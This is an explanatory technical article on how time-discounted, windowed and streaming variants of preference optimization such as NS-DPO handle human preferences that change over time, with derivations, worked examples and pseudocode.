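# Preference optimization with time-discounted or windowed losses when preferences change

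## Why does it matter when a preference was recorded?

Preference optimization is a stage of language model training, usually a late one, in which developers adjust a model to give the kind of answers people prefer. The training data consists of comparisons, each made by a person who reads a prompt and two responses and marks the better response. Developers collect thousands of these comparisons, sometimes over months or years, and then train on all of them at once. If people's judgments change during that time, some comparisons no longer match what people want, and the usual training methods can't distinguish them from the rest. Discounting old comparisons, or using only those from a recent window, is meant to fix this.

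### From a comparison to a training loss

For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to rank between four and nine responses to each prompt. A ranking yields one comparison for every pair of responses in it, so nine responses give 36 comparisons. Each record holds the prompt x, the preferred response a and the rejected response a′. Timestamps are often available too, as *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out, but standard training does not use them.

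A comparison is only a yes-or-no record. To learn from many of them, developers need a rule that links such records to a scale of quality, and the common choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians introduced in 1952 for paired comparisons in general. It gives every response a reward score r(x, a), and the probability that one response beats another depends only on the difference between their scores:

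```
P(a beats a′ | x) = σ( r(x, a) − r(x, a′) ),    where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))
```

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. The difference inside it is the log-odds margin between the two responses. A margin of 0 means an even split, +0.85 means that a wins about 70% of the time, and −0.85 means about 30%.

In the older procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first fit a separate reward model to the comparisons. They then train the language model, π, to earn high scores without straying far from a reference model, π_ref, which is normally a copy of the model from before this stage:

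```
maximise over π:   E[ r(x, a) ] − τ · KL( π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x) )
```

KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The parameter τ, which many papers write as β, sets how strongly the objective penalizes the model for departing from the reference. A large τ keeps the model near the reference, while the rewards dominate when τ is small.

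Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to skip the reward model. Their method, DPO, starts from the known solution of the objective above. The best possible model multiplies each reference probability by an exponential of the reward and then rescales, so that the probabilities sum to one:

```
π*(a|x) = π_ref(a|x) · exp( r(x, a)/τ ) / Z(x)
```

Solving this equation for the reward gives

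```
r(x, a) = τ log[ π*(a|x) / π_ref(a|x) ] + τ log Z(x)
```

The rescaling term Z(x) is a sum over every possible response and nobody can compute it in practice. But it depends only on the prompt. The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and in that difference Z(x) cancels. What remains is the implicit reward, τ log[π(a|x)/π_ref(a|x)]: τ times the log of how much more likely the trained model makes a response than the reference model does. Writing h for the difference in implicit reward between the preferred and the rejected response, the DPO loss is

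```
h = τ log[ π(a|x) / π_ref(a|x) ] − τ log[ π(a′|x) / π_ref(a′|x) ]
loss = − Σ log σ(h),   summed over all comparisons
```

This is an ordinary classification loss on the language model itself. Each comparison pushes the probability of the preferred response up and that of the rejected response down. The size of this update is proportional to σ(−h), so it is large while the model ranks the pair incorrectly and shrinks as the model's ranking increasingly matches the recorded preference.

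### Where time drops out

None of these formulas includes the date of a comparison. The reward depends only on the prompt and the response, and the loss gives a comparison from two years ago the same weight as one from yesterday. Weighting all comparisons equally, regardless of age, is called pooling. Rafailov and colleagues take their "static dataset of comparisons" to come from a single preference distribution. This assumes that preferences are stationary, meaning that they do not change over time. Under that assumption, a comparison that contradicts the majority can only be random variation around a fixed probability.

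Preference drift is a change over time in the probability that people prefer one given response to another. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), who proposed the discounted version of DPO in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, observe that such changes "appear as label noise" to a method that assumes preferences stay fixed. If people who preferred response A come to prefer response B, the method can't distinguish the newer comparisons from labelling mistakes.

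Preferences change for ordinary reasons, including new information, a changed audience and social influence, which Son and colleagues list. Revised guidelines can also change the preferences that labellers record. Ouyang and colleagues report that their instructions to labellers "evolved over the course of the project". Their labellers put helpfulness first when they produced the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. The same pair of responses could therefore get a different verdict even if nobody's taste had changed. Judging outputs can also change people's criteria. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), people who graded model outputs added to or refined their criteria as they met new kinds of bad output, which the paper calls criteria drift. Models may also change the tastes of the people who use them, which is a harder problem than drift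 that the model doesn't cause.

There is limited direct evidence that new information changes preferences. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026), eight people rated chatbot conversations, then rated them again about two days later, after an email suggested that they might have acted on the advice. Of the 40 trust ratings that changed, 32 went down. One participant had passed on a chatbot's account of a workplace policy with full confidence, then learned from a colleague that the policy had been repealed. The study shows how drift can arise, but it provides little evidence of its size because it had only 71 follow-ups and collected ratings of single conversations rather than comparisons.

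Another plausible cause is that users grow accustomed to better answers. The evidence here is more extensive, but it fits the idea of drift less well. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for one of them, a tie, or "both are bad". They kept only pairs of models whose versions never changed. Between May 2023 and August 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes on the same pair rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, from a base averaging 17.1%, and it also rose within individual voters. Users' standards therefore went up. But among the 2024 votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share had no trend, with a 95% interval of −1.9 to +1.9 points for the change over 7.4 months.

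DPO trains on which response wins, so users becoming pickier in this way would leave most of its data intact. The result concerns which model wins on average, however, so opposite changes in particular pairs could cancel out, and in the sparse data from 2023 the stronger model's share did fall for some months. Still, it is a reason not to assume that old comparisons are out of date because users have become more demanding. Absolute labels such as "acceptable" seem to go out of date faster than choices between two answers.

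### A preference that reverses

A made-up example shows the effect of pooling when comparisons go stale. People compare two responses to the same prompt, A and B, over 100 time steps, with the same number of comparisons at each step. A beats B with probability 0.8 for the first 80 steps and 0.3 for the last 20.

Pooling estimates a single win probability for the whole period:

```
0.80 × 0.8 + 0.20 × 0.3 = 0.70
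```

The fitted log-odds margin is log(0.70/0.30), or about +0.85. The current margin is log(0.30/0.70), or about −0.85, so the fitted margin happens to have the right size but has the wrong sign.

Under the DPO loss, each record in which A won pushes the margin h up with force σ(−h), and each record in which B won pushes it down with force σ(h). With 70% of records favoring A and 30% favoring B, training settles where the total forces balance, at σ(h) = 0.70, or h = +0.85. If training began from a model that already had the correct current margin of −0.85, the upward force would be 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.49 and the downward force 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.09, so training would move the model away from the right answer.

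How much this matters for the trained model depends on τ. Suppose the reference model gives A and B equal probability. With τ = 1, a model that fits the pooled data exactly is 7/3 times as likely to produce A as B. With τ = 0.1, it is nearly 4,800 times as likely to produce A, even though seven in ten people now prefer B.

Collecting more comparisons at each step does not correct the pooled margin. Going from one comparison per step to a hundred cuts the standard error from about 0.2 to about 0.02, but the estimate still converges to +0.85, so a developer who looked only at the error bar would grow more confident in the wrong sign. The estimate does improve slowly as time passes. If the new preference holds and comparisons keep arriving at the same rate, the pooled share falls below one half only after the new regime has lasted more than 120 steps, 1.5 times the length of the old one.

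### What else can look like drift

Comparisons in a dataset can conflict for reasons other than a change in preferences, and a method that favours recent comparisons is the wrong way to address most of those reasons.

Random noise within one person is probably the most common reason that preference labels conflict. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found that the typical annotator in PRISM and PluriHarms, two datasets of human preference scores, routinely answered similar prompts inconsistently. This noise does much less harm than drift. Suppose inattention reverses one label in ten at random. A true win probability of 0.3 then appears as 0.34, and the log-odds margin shrinks from −0.85 to −0.66. At any error rate below one half, the margin is too weak but has the right sign. If noise is the only problem, old comparisons are as informative as new ones, so discarding them only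 loses precision.

In real people, drift and noise occur together. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked some 400 people to choose which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, over three to five sessions spanning up to two weeks. Six of the choices appeared twice in every session. On average, people departed from their usual answer about 6–20% of the time, and more often when the choice was hard. That figure includes repeats within a session as well as repeats days apart, so it cannot all be drift. Some of the change looks like drift, because models fitted to a person's separate sessions agreed less the further apart the sessions were, though the correlation was weak (−0.12). For the least stable participants, a model trained on one session usually became less accurate as they answered more questions.

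Keswani and colleagues conclude that reweighting towards recent choices could suit legitimate changes of mind, while noise-robust training suits random variation. They concede that it is often impossible to tell the two apart from choices alone. For example, some participants relied on fewer features of the patients as the sessions went on, perhaps because they had worked out what they cared about or because they were tired.

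Disagreement between people differs from drift, but it can produce the same win count. The labellers who produced training data for Ouyang and colleagues agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, even at a single company and under shared instructions. If 70% of a population has always preferred A and 30% has always preferred B, pooled comparisons put A's win probability at 0.70. That is the same number as in the reversal above, but here it correctly describes the population today. The win count alone can't distinguish the two cases, whereas timestamps make it easy to tell a steady 0.70 from 0.8 followed by 0.3. Disagreement can still lead to drift, as defined above, when the mix of raters changes, because the pooled probability can then move even though no individual has changed their mind.

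The overall win rate can also change because people send different prompts, even if preferences for each kind of prompt stay the same. Suppose detailed answers beat brief ones 80% of the time on technical questions and 30% of the time in casual chat, and neither figure changes. If a service begins with technical users and later fills up with casual ones, the overall win rate of detailed answers falls from 0.8 towards 0.3, just as in the reversal, but the old comparisons are still accurate. The Bradley-Terry model conditions on the prompt, so a language model that can distinguish the two kinds of question could learn both preferences from pooled data. Discounting the older records would instead discard most of the developer's information about technical questions. Son and colleagues keep the distribution of prompts fixed in their formulation, so it does not cover this kind of shift.

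Separating changes in preferences from changes in prompts and models takes some care. When Chen and colleagues adjusted for the language, content and difficulty of prompts, and for conversation length, the monthly rise in "both are bad" votes fell only from 1.71 to 1.57 points, so changing prompts explained little of the rise as far as they could measure. However, their log contained no prompt text, and they suggest a stricter test in which people judge the same saved prompts and answers again in each period. New prompts or models cannot explain a change in these verdicts, and collecting enough of them will average out the noise.

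## How do discounted, windowed and streaming updates treat an old comparison?

These methods keep the Bradley-Terry model and the DPO loss, and change only how much each comparison counts. With discounting or a window, the developer chooses the weight for each age before training begins, while with streaming updates the size of the training step determines the weight implicitly.

### Adding a discount to DPO

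Son and colleagues begin by letting rewards depend on time. In the dynamic Bradley-Terry model a response has the score r(x, a, t) at time step t, so the same pair can have different win probabilities at different times:

```
P(a beats a′ | x, t) = σ( r(x, a, t) − r(x, a′, t) )
```

Each record now needs a fourth entry, the time step t_i at which someone made the judgment. The training data covers steps 1 to T − 1, and the developer wants a good model for the present step, T.

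One could try to estimate the whole path of the reward, with a separate function for every time step, but this would require assumptions about how rewards move from one step to the next. NS-DPO estimates only the reward at time T. It scores every comparison with that one function, however old the comparison is, and multiplies the comparison's term in the log-likelihood by a discount:

```
L(r) = − Σ γ^(T − t_i − 1) · log σ( r(x_i, a_i, T) − r(x_i, a′_i, T) )
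```

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Comparisons from the newest training step, T − 1, have weight γ⁰ = 1, and each step further back multiplies the weight by γ. With γ = 0.95 and 100 steps of data, the oldest comparisons have a weight of about 0.006. As γ approaches 1, all the weights approach 1, as in pooling.

The discounted loss treats a judgment made at step 30 as if it reflected current preferences rather than those at step 30, so it is not the true likelihood of the data. Giving older judgments less weight reduces the resulting error, assuming they are generally further from current preferences.

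From here the derivation follows ordinary DPO, with the reward at time T in place of a fixed one. The implicit reward has the same form as before, except that its rescaling term, Z_T(x), now depends on the time as well as the prompt. The term still cancels, because the two responses in a comparison share a prompt and the loss scores both of them at time T. With h_i for the difference in implicit reward between the preferred and the rejected response in comparison i, substitution into the discounted likelihood gives the NS-DPO loss:

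```
loss = − Σ γ^(T − t_i − 1) · log σ(h_i)
```

Its gradient with respect to the model's parameters is

```
− τ Σ γ^(T − t_i − 1) · σ(−h_i) · [ ∇ log π(a_i|x_i) − ∇ log π(a′_i|x_i) ]
```

The bracket and the factor σ(−h_i) are the same as in DPO. Only the discount is new, and it changes the size of a comparison's gradient but not its direction.

The factor σ(−h_i) can partly offset the discount. After a reversal, outdated comparisons tend to contradict the ranking of an up-to-date model, so σ(−h_i) is large for them. Take the running example, in which A beats B with probability 0.8 for 80 steps and 0.3 for the last 20, and suppose the model already has the correct margin of −0.85. With γ = 0.95, a record from step 80 in which A won has a discount of 0.36 and a σ factor of 0.70, so its gradient is scaled by about 0.25. The gradient of a new record in which B won is scaled by only slightly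 more, 0.30, and points the other way. Whether the discount works therefore depends on the total weight of old and new comparisons, and training settles where σ(h) equals the weighted share of A's wins.

Age here means the time since someone made a judgment. *Overcoming State Inertia* (2025) uses "temporal weight" to mean a weight on the DPO loss that depends on a turn's position within a conversation, which does not account for outdated judgments.

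Son and colleagues also mention that the target can be the preferences of a date other than the present. A developer could then discount each comparison by how long before or after that date it was made.

### Old preferences in the reference model

In this derivation, only the reward changes over time, while the prompt distribution and the reference model stay fixed. Old preferences can also influence the trained model through this fixed reference model. For their language model experiments, Son and colleagues made the reference model in the usual way, by fine-tuning on the preferred responses in the dataset. They did not weight these responses by age, so a response preferred 90 steps ago counted as much as a recent one.

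The relative probability of two responses in the trained model combines both stages:

```
π(A|x) / π(B|x) = [ π_ref(A|x) / π_ref(B|x) ] · exp( h / τ )
```

Suppose that fine-tuning leaves the reference model producing A and B in the ratio 7:3, their win ratio over all 100 steps, and that the preference stage then learns the current margin of −0.85 perfectly. With τ = 1, the exponential is 3/7, which cancels the reference ratio, so the model produces A and B equally often although 70% of people now prefer B. With τ = 0.1, the value in the language model experiments, the exponential is about 0.0002 and the reference hardly matters.

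Reward accuracy, the main measure in those experiments, compares implicit rewards, which divide out the reference model's probabilities. A model could therefore score well on it and still produce too many outdated responses. An obvious remedy is to apply the same discount or window during fine-tuning.

### Windows and restarts

SW-DPO uses the same loss with a simpler weight:

```
weight = 1 if T − t_i ≤ w,   otherwise 0
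```

A windowed loss counts comparisons from the last w steps fully and ignores older ones. Son and colleagues took the idea from research on bandits, problems where an algorithm repeatedly picks one of several options and learns only from the results of its picks. Exponential discounting also has precedents there.

Windows and discounts differ most on subjects that nobody has judged recently. Suppose the last comparisons about tax questions are 50 steps old. A 40-step window drops them all, so the model's answers to tax questions depend on the reference model and on what carries over from training on other subjects. A discount shrinks the weights of these comparisons by similar factors, so their weighted win share hardly changes. If they don't conflict with anything newer, a model trained for long enough can still fit them, which is useful if the old judgments are still correct but harmful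 otherwise.

Discounted and windowed losses also behave differently when no new data arrives. Each time step multiplies every discounted weight by the same γ, so the comparisons keep their relative weights, and retraining on them would give the same model. A window keeps dropping records as time passes, until none are left.

A restart discards all earlier comparisons, giving them a weight of 0, while comparisons made since the restart have a weight of 1. It works like a window that grows until the next restart empties it. Son and colleagues cite bandit algorithms that restart, but they test only the discount and the window. In the running example, the final estimate would depend on when the restarts happen. Restarting after every 40 steps would happen to begin a new block at step 81, just when preferences reverse, and the final estimate would be 0.30, which is correct. Restarting after every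 50 steps would leave 30 old steps and 20 new ones in the last block, and the estimate would be 0.60.

### How much data remains

A discount factor is hard to judge on its own, but it is easy to convert into a half-life, the age at which a comparison's weight has fallen to one half:

```
half-life = ln 2 / (−ln γ)
```

A comparison's weight halves after 6.6 steps for a discount factor of γ = 0.9, 13.5 for γ = 0.95 and 69 for γ = 0.99. The length of a step matters as much as γ. A factor of 0.95 per day halves the weight in about two weeks, while the same factor per month takes more than a year.

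Discounting also makes the estimate noisier, because fewer comparisons contribute much to it. The effective sample size measures this. If independent results have equal variance s², their weighted average has variance s² Σv² / (Σv)², where v stands for the weights. An ordinary average of n results has variance s²/n. Setting the two equal gives

```
effective sample size = (Σ v)² / Σ v²
```

For a long history with the same number of comparisons at each step, the weights are 1, γ, γ² and so on. Their sum is 1/(1 − γ) and the sum of their squares is 1/(1 − γ²), so the effective sample size is

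```
(1 − γ²) / (1 − γ)² = (1 + γ) / (1 − γ)   steps
```

That is 19 steps for γ = 0.9 and 39 for γ = 0.95, each multiplied by the number of comparisons per step. The formula overstates the effective size when the history is short. For γ = 0.99 it gives 199 steps, but a dataset of 100 steps has an effective size of about 92.

A window of w steps has an effective size of w, so γ = 0.95 and w = 40 are close to a fair match. The average age of their data is also nearly the same, at γ/(1 − γ) = 19 steps for the discount and 19.5 for the window. The window weights its 40 steps equally, while the discount gives most weight to the newest steps and keeps some weight on steps older than the window's 40.

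### The reversal with weights

In the running example, the expected estimate is 0.3 plus half the share of weight on the first 80 steps, so it is correctly below 0.5 only if that share is below 40%. The standard errors below assume one comparison per step.

| Method | Weight on first 80 steps | Estimated probability that A wins | Log-odds margin | Effective steps | Standard error of the probability |
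|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooling | 80% | 0.70 | +0.85 | 100 | 0.04 |
| Window, w = 40 | 50% | 0.55 | +0.20 | 40 | 0.07 |
| Discount, γ = 0.95 | 35% | 0.48 | −0.09 | 39 | 0.07 |
| Discount, γ = 0.9 | 12% | 0.36 | −0.57 | 19 | 0.10 |
| Window, w = 20 | 0% | 0.30 | −0.85 | 20 | 0.10 |

The correct values are 0.30 and −0.85. At nearly equal effective sample size, the discount gives the right sign and the 40-step window gives the wrong one, because the window gives full weight to 20 steps from before the reversal. The 20-step window begins at the reversal, so it has no bias. It also does better than γ = 0.9, which has about the same effective sample size but keeps some weight on old data. But the developer would have to know when preferences changed to choose w = 20.

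The discount only narrowly beats the 40-step window in the example, and the result depends on when the data are checked. With γ = 0.95, the expected estimate first drops below one half 18 steps after the reversal, compared with 25 steps for the window. The example checks the data between those points, at 20 steps. From 33 steps after the reversal, the window gives old data less weight than the discount does. After 40 steps, the window gives old data no weight, while the discount still gives it about 13%.

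A margin that has the right sign on average can still have the wrong sign in a single run, or be much too small. With one comparison per step, an estimate of 0.48 with a standard error of 0.07 would land above one half, and so give the wrong sign, more than a third of the time. With 100 comparisons per step, the standard error is 0.007 and the sign is almost always right, but the margin is still far too small. If the reference model gives A and B equal probability and τ = 0.1, the correct margin makes B about 4,800 times as likely as A. The margin for γ = 0.9 makes B about 300 times as likely, and the margin for γ = 0.95 only about 2.5 times.

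### Running the method

Discounting shrinks the total gradient as well as redistributing it. Over 100 steps, the weights average about 0.2 for γ = 0.95 and 0.1 for γ = 0.9. If a developer compares NS-DPO with DPO at the same learning rate and divides both losses by the number of comparisons, plain gradient descent will take steps about five or ten times smaller under NS-DPO, respectively. Any difference in results could then come from undertraining. To avoid this, Son and colleagues normalized the gradient scale for each method in their synthetic experiments. Optimizers that divide each update by the typical size of recent gradients cancel most of a constant factor, but a fixed limit on gradient size would still affect the methods differently.

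The simplest correction is to rescale the weights so that they average 1 over the whole dataset:

```
input: comparisons (x, a, a′, t), present T, γ or w, τ, reference model π_ref

for each comparison i:
    age = T − t_i − 1
    v_i = γ^age                      # NS-DPO
          or (1 if age < w else 0)   # SW-DPO
c = n / Σ v_i                        # the average weight becomes 1

π = copy of π_ref
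repeat until training ends:
    draw a random batch of b comparisons
    compute h_i for each comparison in the batch
    loss = −(1/b) Σ c · v_i · log σ(h_i)
    update π by one gradient step on the loss
```

The constant c has to be computed over the whole dataset. If a developer normalized within each batch instead, a batch of only old comparisons would have as much influence as a batch of new ones, which would partly undo the discount.

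NS-DPO takes about as much computation as DPO. It adds one multiplication per comparison, and most of the computation is still running the language model on both responses. With γ = 0.95 and 100 steps, however, the older half of the data takes half the computation but has only about 7% of the weight. Sampling comparisons in proportion to their weight, then weighting them equally in the loss, gives the same gradient on average and uses less computation on old ones. A window reduces computation more directly, since a pass over the last 20 steps takes a fifth as long as a pass over all 100.

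The method also needs a reliable date for each judgment, not the date on which someone wrote the prompt or uploaded the file. If a company merges an old dataset into a new one and stamps every record with the merger date, NS-DPO will treat outdated judgments as recent. Small errors matter less. With γ = 0.95, a date that is wrong by one step changes the judgment's weight by about 5%.

Even with accurate dates, discounting can leave too much weight on old data if the number of comparisons varies a lot between time steps, because the discount applies to each comparison and not to each step as a whole. Suppose the developer in the running example had collected ten times as many comparisons per step before the reversal as after it. The old data would then have 85% of the weight even with γ = 0.95, and the estimate would be 0.72. Dividing each comparison's weight by the number of comparisons in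 its step would bring the estimate back to 0.48 but make it noisier.

### Forgetting in streaming updates

A developer who updates the current model with each new batch of comparisons, and never returns to the old ones, also gives old data less weight. A running average shows this exactly. Let p be the current estimate that A beats B, and let y be 1 if A wins the next comparison and 0 if B does:

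```
p ← p + α (y − p)
```

A streaming update replaces the running average p with (1 − α)p + αy, where y is the newest result, so each update multiplies the weight of every earlier result by 1 − α. A constant α of 0.05 therefore gives a discount factor of 0.95 without storing old comparisons. If α is instead 1/n, where n is the number of comparisons so far, the running average equals the pooled average.

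A gradient step on the Bradley-Terry loss behaves in nearly the same way. For a single log-odds margin h and a learning rate η, the update is

```
h ← h + η ( y − σ(h) )
```

Each later update multiplies the effect of a small change in an old result by 1 − η · σ(h) · (1 − σ(h)). When h is near 0, this factor is 1 − η/4, which is 0.95 for η = 0.2. With the same η, it is 0.968 when the model gives A an 80% chance. Forgetting is therefore only roughly exponential, and it is slower when the predicted probability is near 0 or 1. In the running example, suppose the margin has settled at its correct value of +1.39 before the reversal. With η = 0.2 and one comparison per step, and ignoring random variation, the margin falls to about 0 over the last 20 steps. This gives an estimate of 0.50, close to the 0.48 from discounting with γ = 0.95.

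Elo ratings, which began in chess and now also rank language models, use this kind of update. After each game, the winner's rating rises by K(1 − p), where p is the winner's probability of winning, calculated from the two ratings before the game. The loser's rating falls by the same amount. *An Analysis of Elo Rating Systems via Markov Chains* (2024) describes this as stochastic gradient descent with a fixed step size on the Bradley-Terry likelihood. Szczecinski (2026), in *New insights into Elo algorithm for practitioners and statisticians*, shows that this description is exact only if the expected score is a logistic function of the rating difference.

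By Szczecinski's formula, the influence of a player's starting rating falls to 37% after about 4s/K matches, where s is the scale of the ratings, about 174 in chess. For K = 20 that is about 35 matches, similar to a discount factor of 0.97 per match. Raising K to 60 cuts this to about 12 matches but triples the variance of the ratings. In his simulation of 30 players, the measured variance was within about 1% of the predicted value at K = 20 and about 11% above it at K = 60. According to *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (2025), people usually choose a fixed learning rate between about 0.06 and 0.23 in logistic units. By Szczecinski's formula, these rates give half-lives of about 48 and 12 matches.

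If comparisons are rare, even a constant step size can reduce the influence of old ones too slowly. Szczecinski examined six years of the FIFA men's football ranking and found that most national teams' ratings had not converged.

Some rankings show both a streaming estimate and a full refit. *CoArena* (2026), which ranks AI agents, updates its streaming ratings after each vote but publishes a rating refitted to the data as the official one. Its K falls from 48 for a new agent towards 12 for one with many battles, so a new agent's rating moves faster than an established one's. *CoArena* attributes the gap between the two ratings to the "path dependence of the online method". Part of that path dependence is useful when agents or voters change, because the streaming rating depends more on recent votes. By Szczecinski's formula, an agent's old rating loses 63% of its influence in about 58 battles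 at K = 12, if every battle counts fully.

*Gradient Equilibrium in Online Learning* (2025) compares constant and decaying learning rates for Elo on Chatbot Arena votes. The decaying rates gave much smoother scores, but the bias in predicted win rates took longer to disappear. The paper's guarantee of unbiased predictions applies to the average over a long sequence of votes. A rating could be too high in one period and too low in another and still meet the guarantee, so the guarantee doesn't show that the current rating is right.

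### Streaming updates to a language model

Elo stores a separate rating for each player and changes it only when that player competes, so a retired player's rating stays the same however many years pass. Streaming updates therefore forget an old comparison according to how many updates follow it, while NS-DPO discounts it by date. In a language model, different subjects share parameters, so training on medical questions can weaken what the model learned earlier about poetry. But the size of this effect is hard to predict, and an old preference may survive many largely unrelated updates.

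Streaming updates favor recent comparisons only if training processes the data in chronological order. Developers usually shuffle comparisons before training, which removes any link between a comparison's age and its position in the sequence.

Even then, a standard learning-rate schedule can cancel the effect. In *Straight to Zero*, Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of language models from scratch and found that lowering the learning rate linearly to zero worked best at compute-optimal dataset sizes. They explain that a falling rate averages out noise by spreading weight more evenly over past updates, but if it falls too fast, the final updates can have little influence. If comparisons arrive in chronological order, those final updates contain the current preferences. In the running average above, suppose α falls linearly from 0.1 to 0 over the 100 steps, which keeps its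 average at 0.05. The last 20 steps then have only 17% of the weight, and the estimate is 0.71, slightly worse than pooling, compared with 0.48 for a constant α of 0.05.

AdamW, an optimizer that most language model developers use, adds another source of forgetting. At each step it multiplies the model's parameters by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay, before adding the new update. *How to set AdamW's weight decay* (2024) shows that the parameters are therefore an exponentially weighted average of past updates, with a timescale of 1/(ηλ) steps. This forgetting can matter in training from scratch, but preference training typically uses much smaller learning rates. With η = 0.000001 and λ = 0.1, the timescale is ten million steps, far longer than a typical preference-training run. Most of the forgetting in a preference stream must then come from new comparisons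 whose updates counteract those from old ones.

A constant step size also implies an assumption about how fast preferences change. *A State-Space Perspective on Modelling and Inference for Online Skill Rating* (2023) interprets the ratio of Elo's step size to its scale as the speed at which players' skills vary. A developer who picks a learning rate for a stream of comparisons is, perhaps unintentionally, making a similar assumption about preference drift.

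## What do these methods assume about how preferences change?

Discounts, windows and constant step sizes all give recent comparisons more weight than old ones. Whether that helps depends on how preferences change. Son and colleagues state several conditions in their analysis of NS-DPO, and weighting comparisons by age alone adds others that are easy to miss.

### The conditions in the NS-DPO analysis

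The analysis covers a simplified, log-linear language model. This model describes each prompt and response by d fixed numbers, the features φ(x, a), and its only trainable part is a parameter vector θ of the same length:

```
π_θ(a|x) = exp( φ(x, a)·θ ) / Σ_b exp( φ(x, b)·θ )
```

The features could be the activations in a language model's last hidden layer. The analysis assumes that the model's representation of text stays fixed, although real preference training usually changes it too. Each time step t has its own best parameter vector, θ*_t, which changes as preferences drift. Son and colleagues assume that a dynamic Bradley-Terry model with that parameter generates the labels at step t.

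The model can learn a change in preferences only if the fixed features can express it, however well the developer chooses γ. In a sports league the same teams meet repeatedly, so anyone can see a win rate change, but in a preference dataset people often judge a given pair of responses only once. Drift then shows up only through features that many pairs share, for example if recent comparisons across many prompts favor shorter answers.

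Son and colleagues then make five numbered assumptions. They cap the length of the feature vectors at L and of the parameter vectors at W, which keeps every win probability away from 0 and 1. The logistic curve is almost flat near those extremes, so comparisons provide little information about the exact margin. At a margin of 5, the curve's slope is about 40 times smaller than at 0.

Son and colleagues also require the entries of each θ*_t to sum to zero. The Bradley-Terry model depends only on differences in reward, so several parameter vectors can sometimes describe the same preferences, and two such vectors could be far apart even if preferences had not changed. The constraint isn't always needed. In their synthetic experiment, the true parameters start at (1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0), which sums to 4, but the features vary enough between responses to determine θ.

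Two assumptions concern coverage. First, the reference model's responses must vary in every direction of the feature space. If the model never writes short answers, comparisons among its responses can't show that people now want them. Second, the number of comparisons in every time step must fall between some minimum and some maximum, because the analysis assumes no knowledge of how preferences move between steps. Developers who collect comparisons in occasional campaigns would violate this assumption if each step were a month. They could treat each campaign as one step, but γ would then discount a two-year gap no more than a one-month gap.

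The remaining assumption is the variation budget, B_T, which limits the total distance that the best parameter travels:

```
Σ ‖θ*_{t+1} − θ*_t‖ ≤ B_T,   summed over t = 1, …, T − 1
```

The budget comes from research on bandits, where *Regret Bounds for Generalized Linear Bandits under Parameter Drift* (Faury, Russac and colleagues, 2021) uses it as a general measure of how much an environment changes. It adds up the distance preferences move, regardless of how fast they move. In the running example, the log-odds margin moves from +1.39 to −0.85, which uses a budget of about 2.2 whether people change their minds in one step or gradually over 80. A large budget doesn't imply that old data is badly out of date. A margin that alternates between −0.80 and −0.85 at each of 100 transitions uses a budget of 5, even though the oldest comparisons are practically as good as the newest.

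### Is a variation budget a mild assumption?

Son and colleagues call the budget "a mild assumption on the temporal variation". It is mild about the form of the drift, since preferences may change suddenly, gradually or both, at any time.

The difficulty is the size of the budget. Since no parameter vector is longer than W, θ* can't move further than 2W in one step, so a budget of 2W(T − 1) always holds. An assumption that some budget exists would add nothing. Son and colleagues assume more than that: B_T is "a known constant", and both their error guarantee and their recommended discount factor depend on it:

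```
γ = 1 − √( B_T / (dT) )
```

Their synthetic experiment shows how much the choice of budget matters. θ* has 8 entries and a norm of 2, and it turns gradually from (1, 0, 1, 0, …) to (0, 1, 0, 1, …) during the middle third of 100 steps. Its path is about 3.14 long, which gives γ = 0.94. Someone who knew only that the norm of θ* never exceeds 2 would have to allow a budget of 400, which gives γ = 0.30 and an effective sample size of less than two steps out of 100. Both budgets are valid upper bounds, but the larger one would make a developer discard nearly all the data.

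The formula fails for still larger budgets because γ becomes negative once B_T exceeds dT. In *Nonstationary Generalized Linear Bandits with Discounted Online Mirror Descent*, Lee and Oh (2026) point out the same problem in earlier discount formulas for bandits, including that of Faury and colleagues, and explicitly restrict γ to avoid it.

Nobody observes B_T, and it is hard to estimate. Suppose preferences never change, and a developer estimates one margin separately at each of 100 steps, from 20 comparisons per step. Each estimate has a standard error of about 0.45, so successive estimates differ by about 0.5 on average. These differences add up to an apparent path length of about 50, when the true length is 0. Averaging over neighboring steps would remove much of this noise, but the developer would have to decide how many steps to average, which is the same problem as choosing a window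 for the loss.

Intuition about people isn't enough to set the budget either, because θ* describes the best language model, not the preferences themselves. The margin between two responses is τ times the difference in their features times θ − θ_ref, where θ_ref is the reference model's parameter. If the responses differ by 1 in a single feature, the reversal in the running example moves θ* by about 2.2 when τ = 1 and by about 22 when τ = 0.1. Rescaling the features also changes the budget.

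This assumption puts few limits on the form of drift but a strict limit on its total. The training loss doesn't contain B_T, so a developer can run NS-DPO with any γ between 0 and 1, but a γ chosen without B_T needs some other justification.

### What weighting by age adds

NS-DPO learns one reward function for everyone. According to *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026), earlier work proved that when people's preferences differ, a single Bradley-Terry reward converges to a Borda ranking even with unlimited data. A Borda ranking orders responses by their average win rate against the alternatives, so it depends on which alternatives are in the dataset. Suppose 60% of people rank three responses A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. While the dataset compares only A with B, A ranks first with 60% of the wins. If developers later add C and compare all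 pairs equally often, A's average win rate is still 60%, but B wins 40% against A and 100% against C, for an average of 70%. A reward fitted to the recent data therefore ranks B first, which looks like a change in preferences even though nobody's preferences changed.

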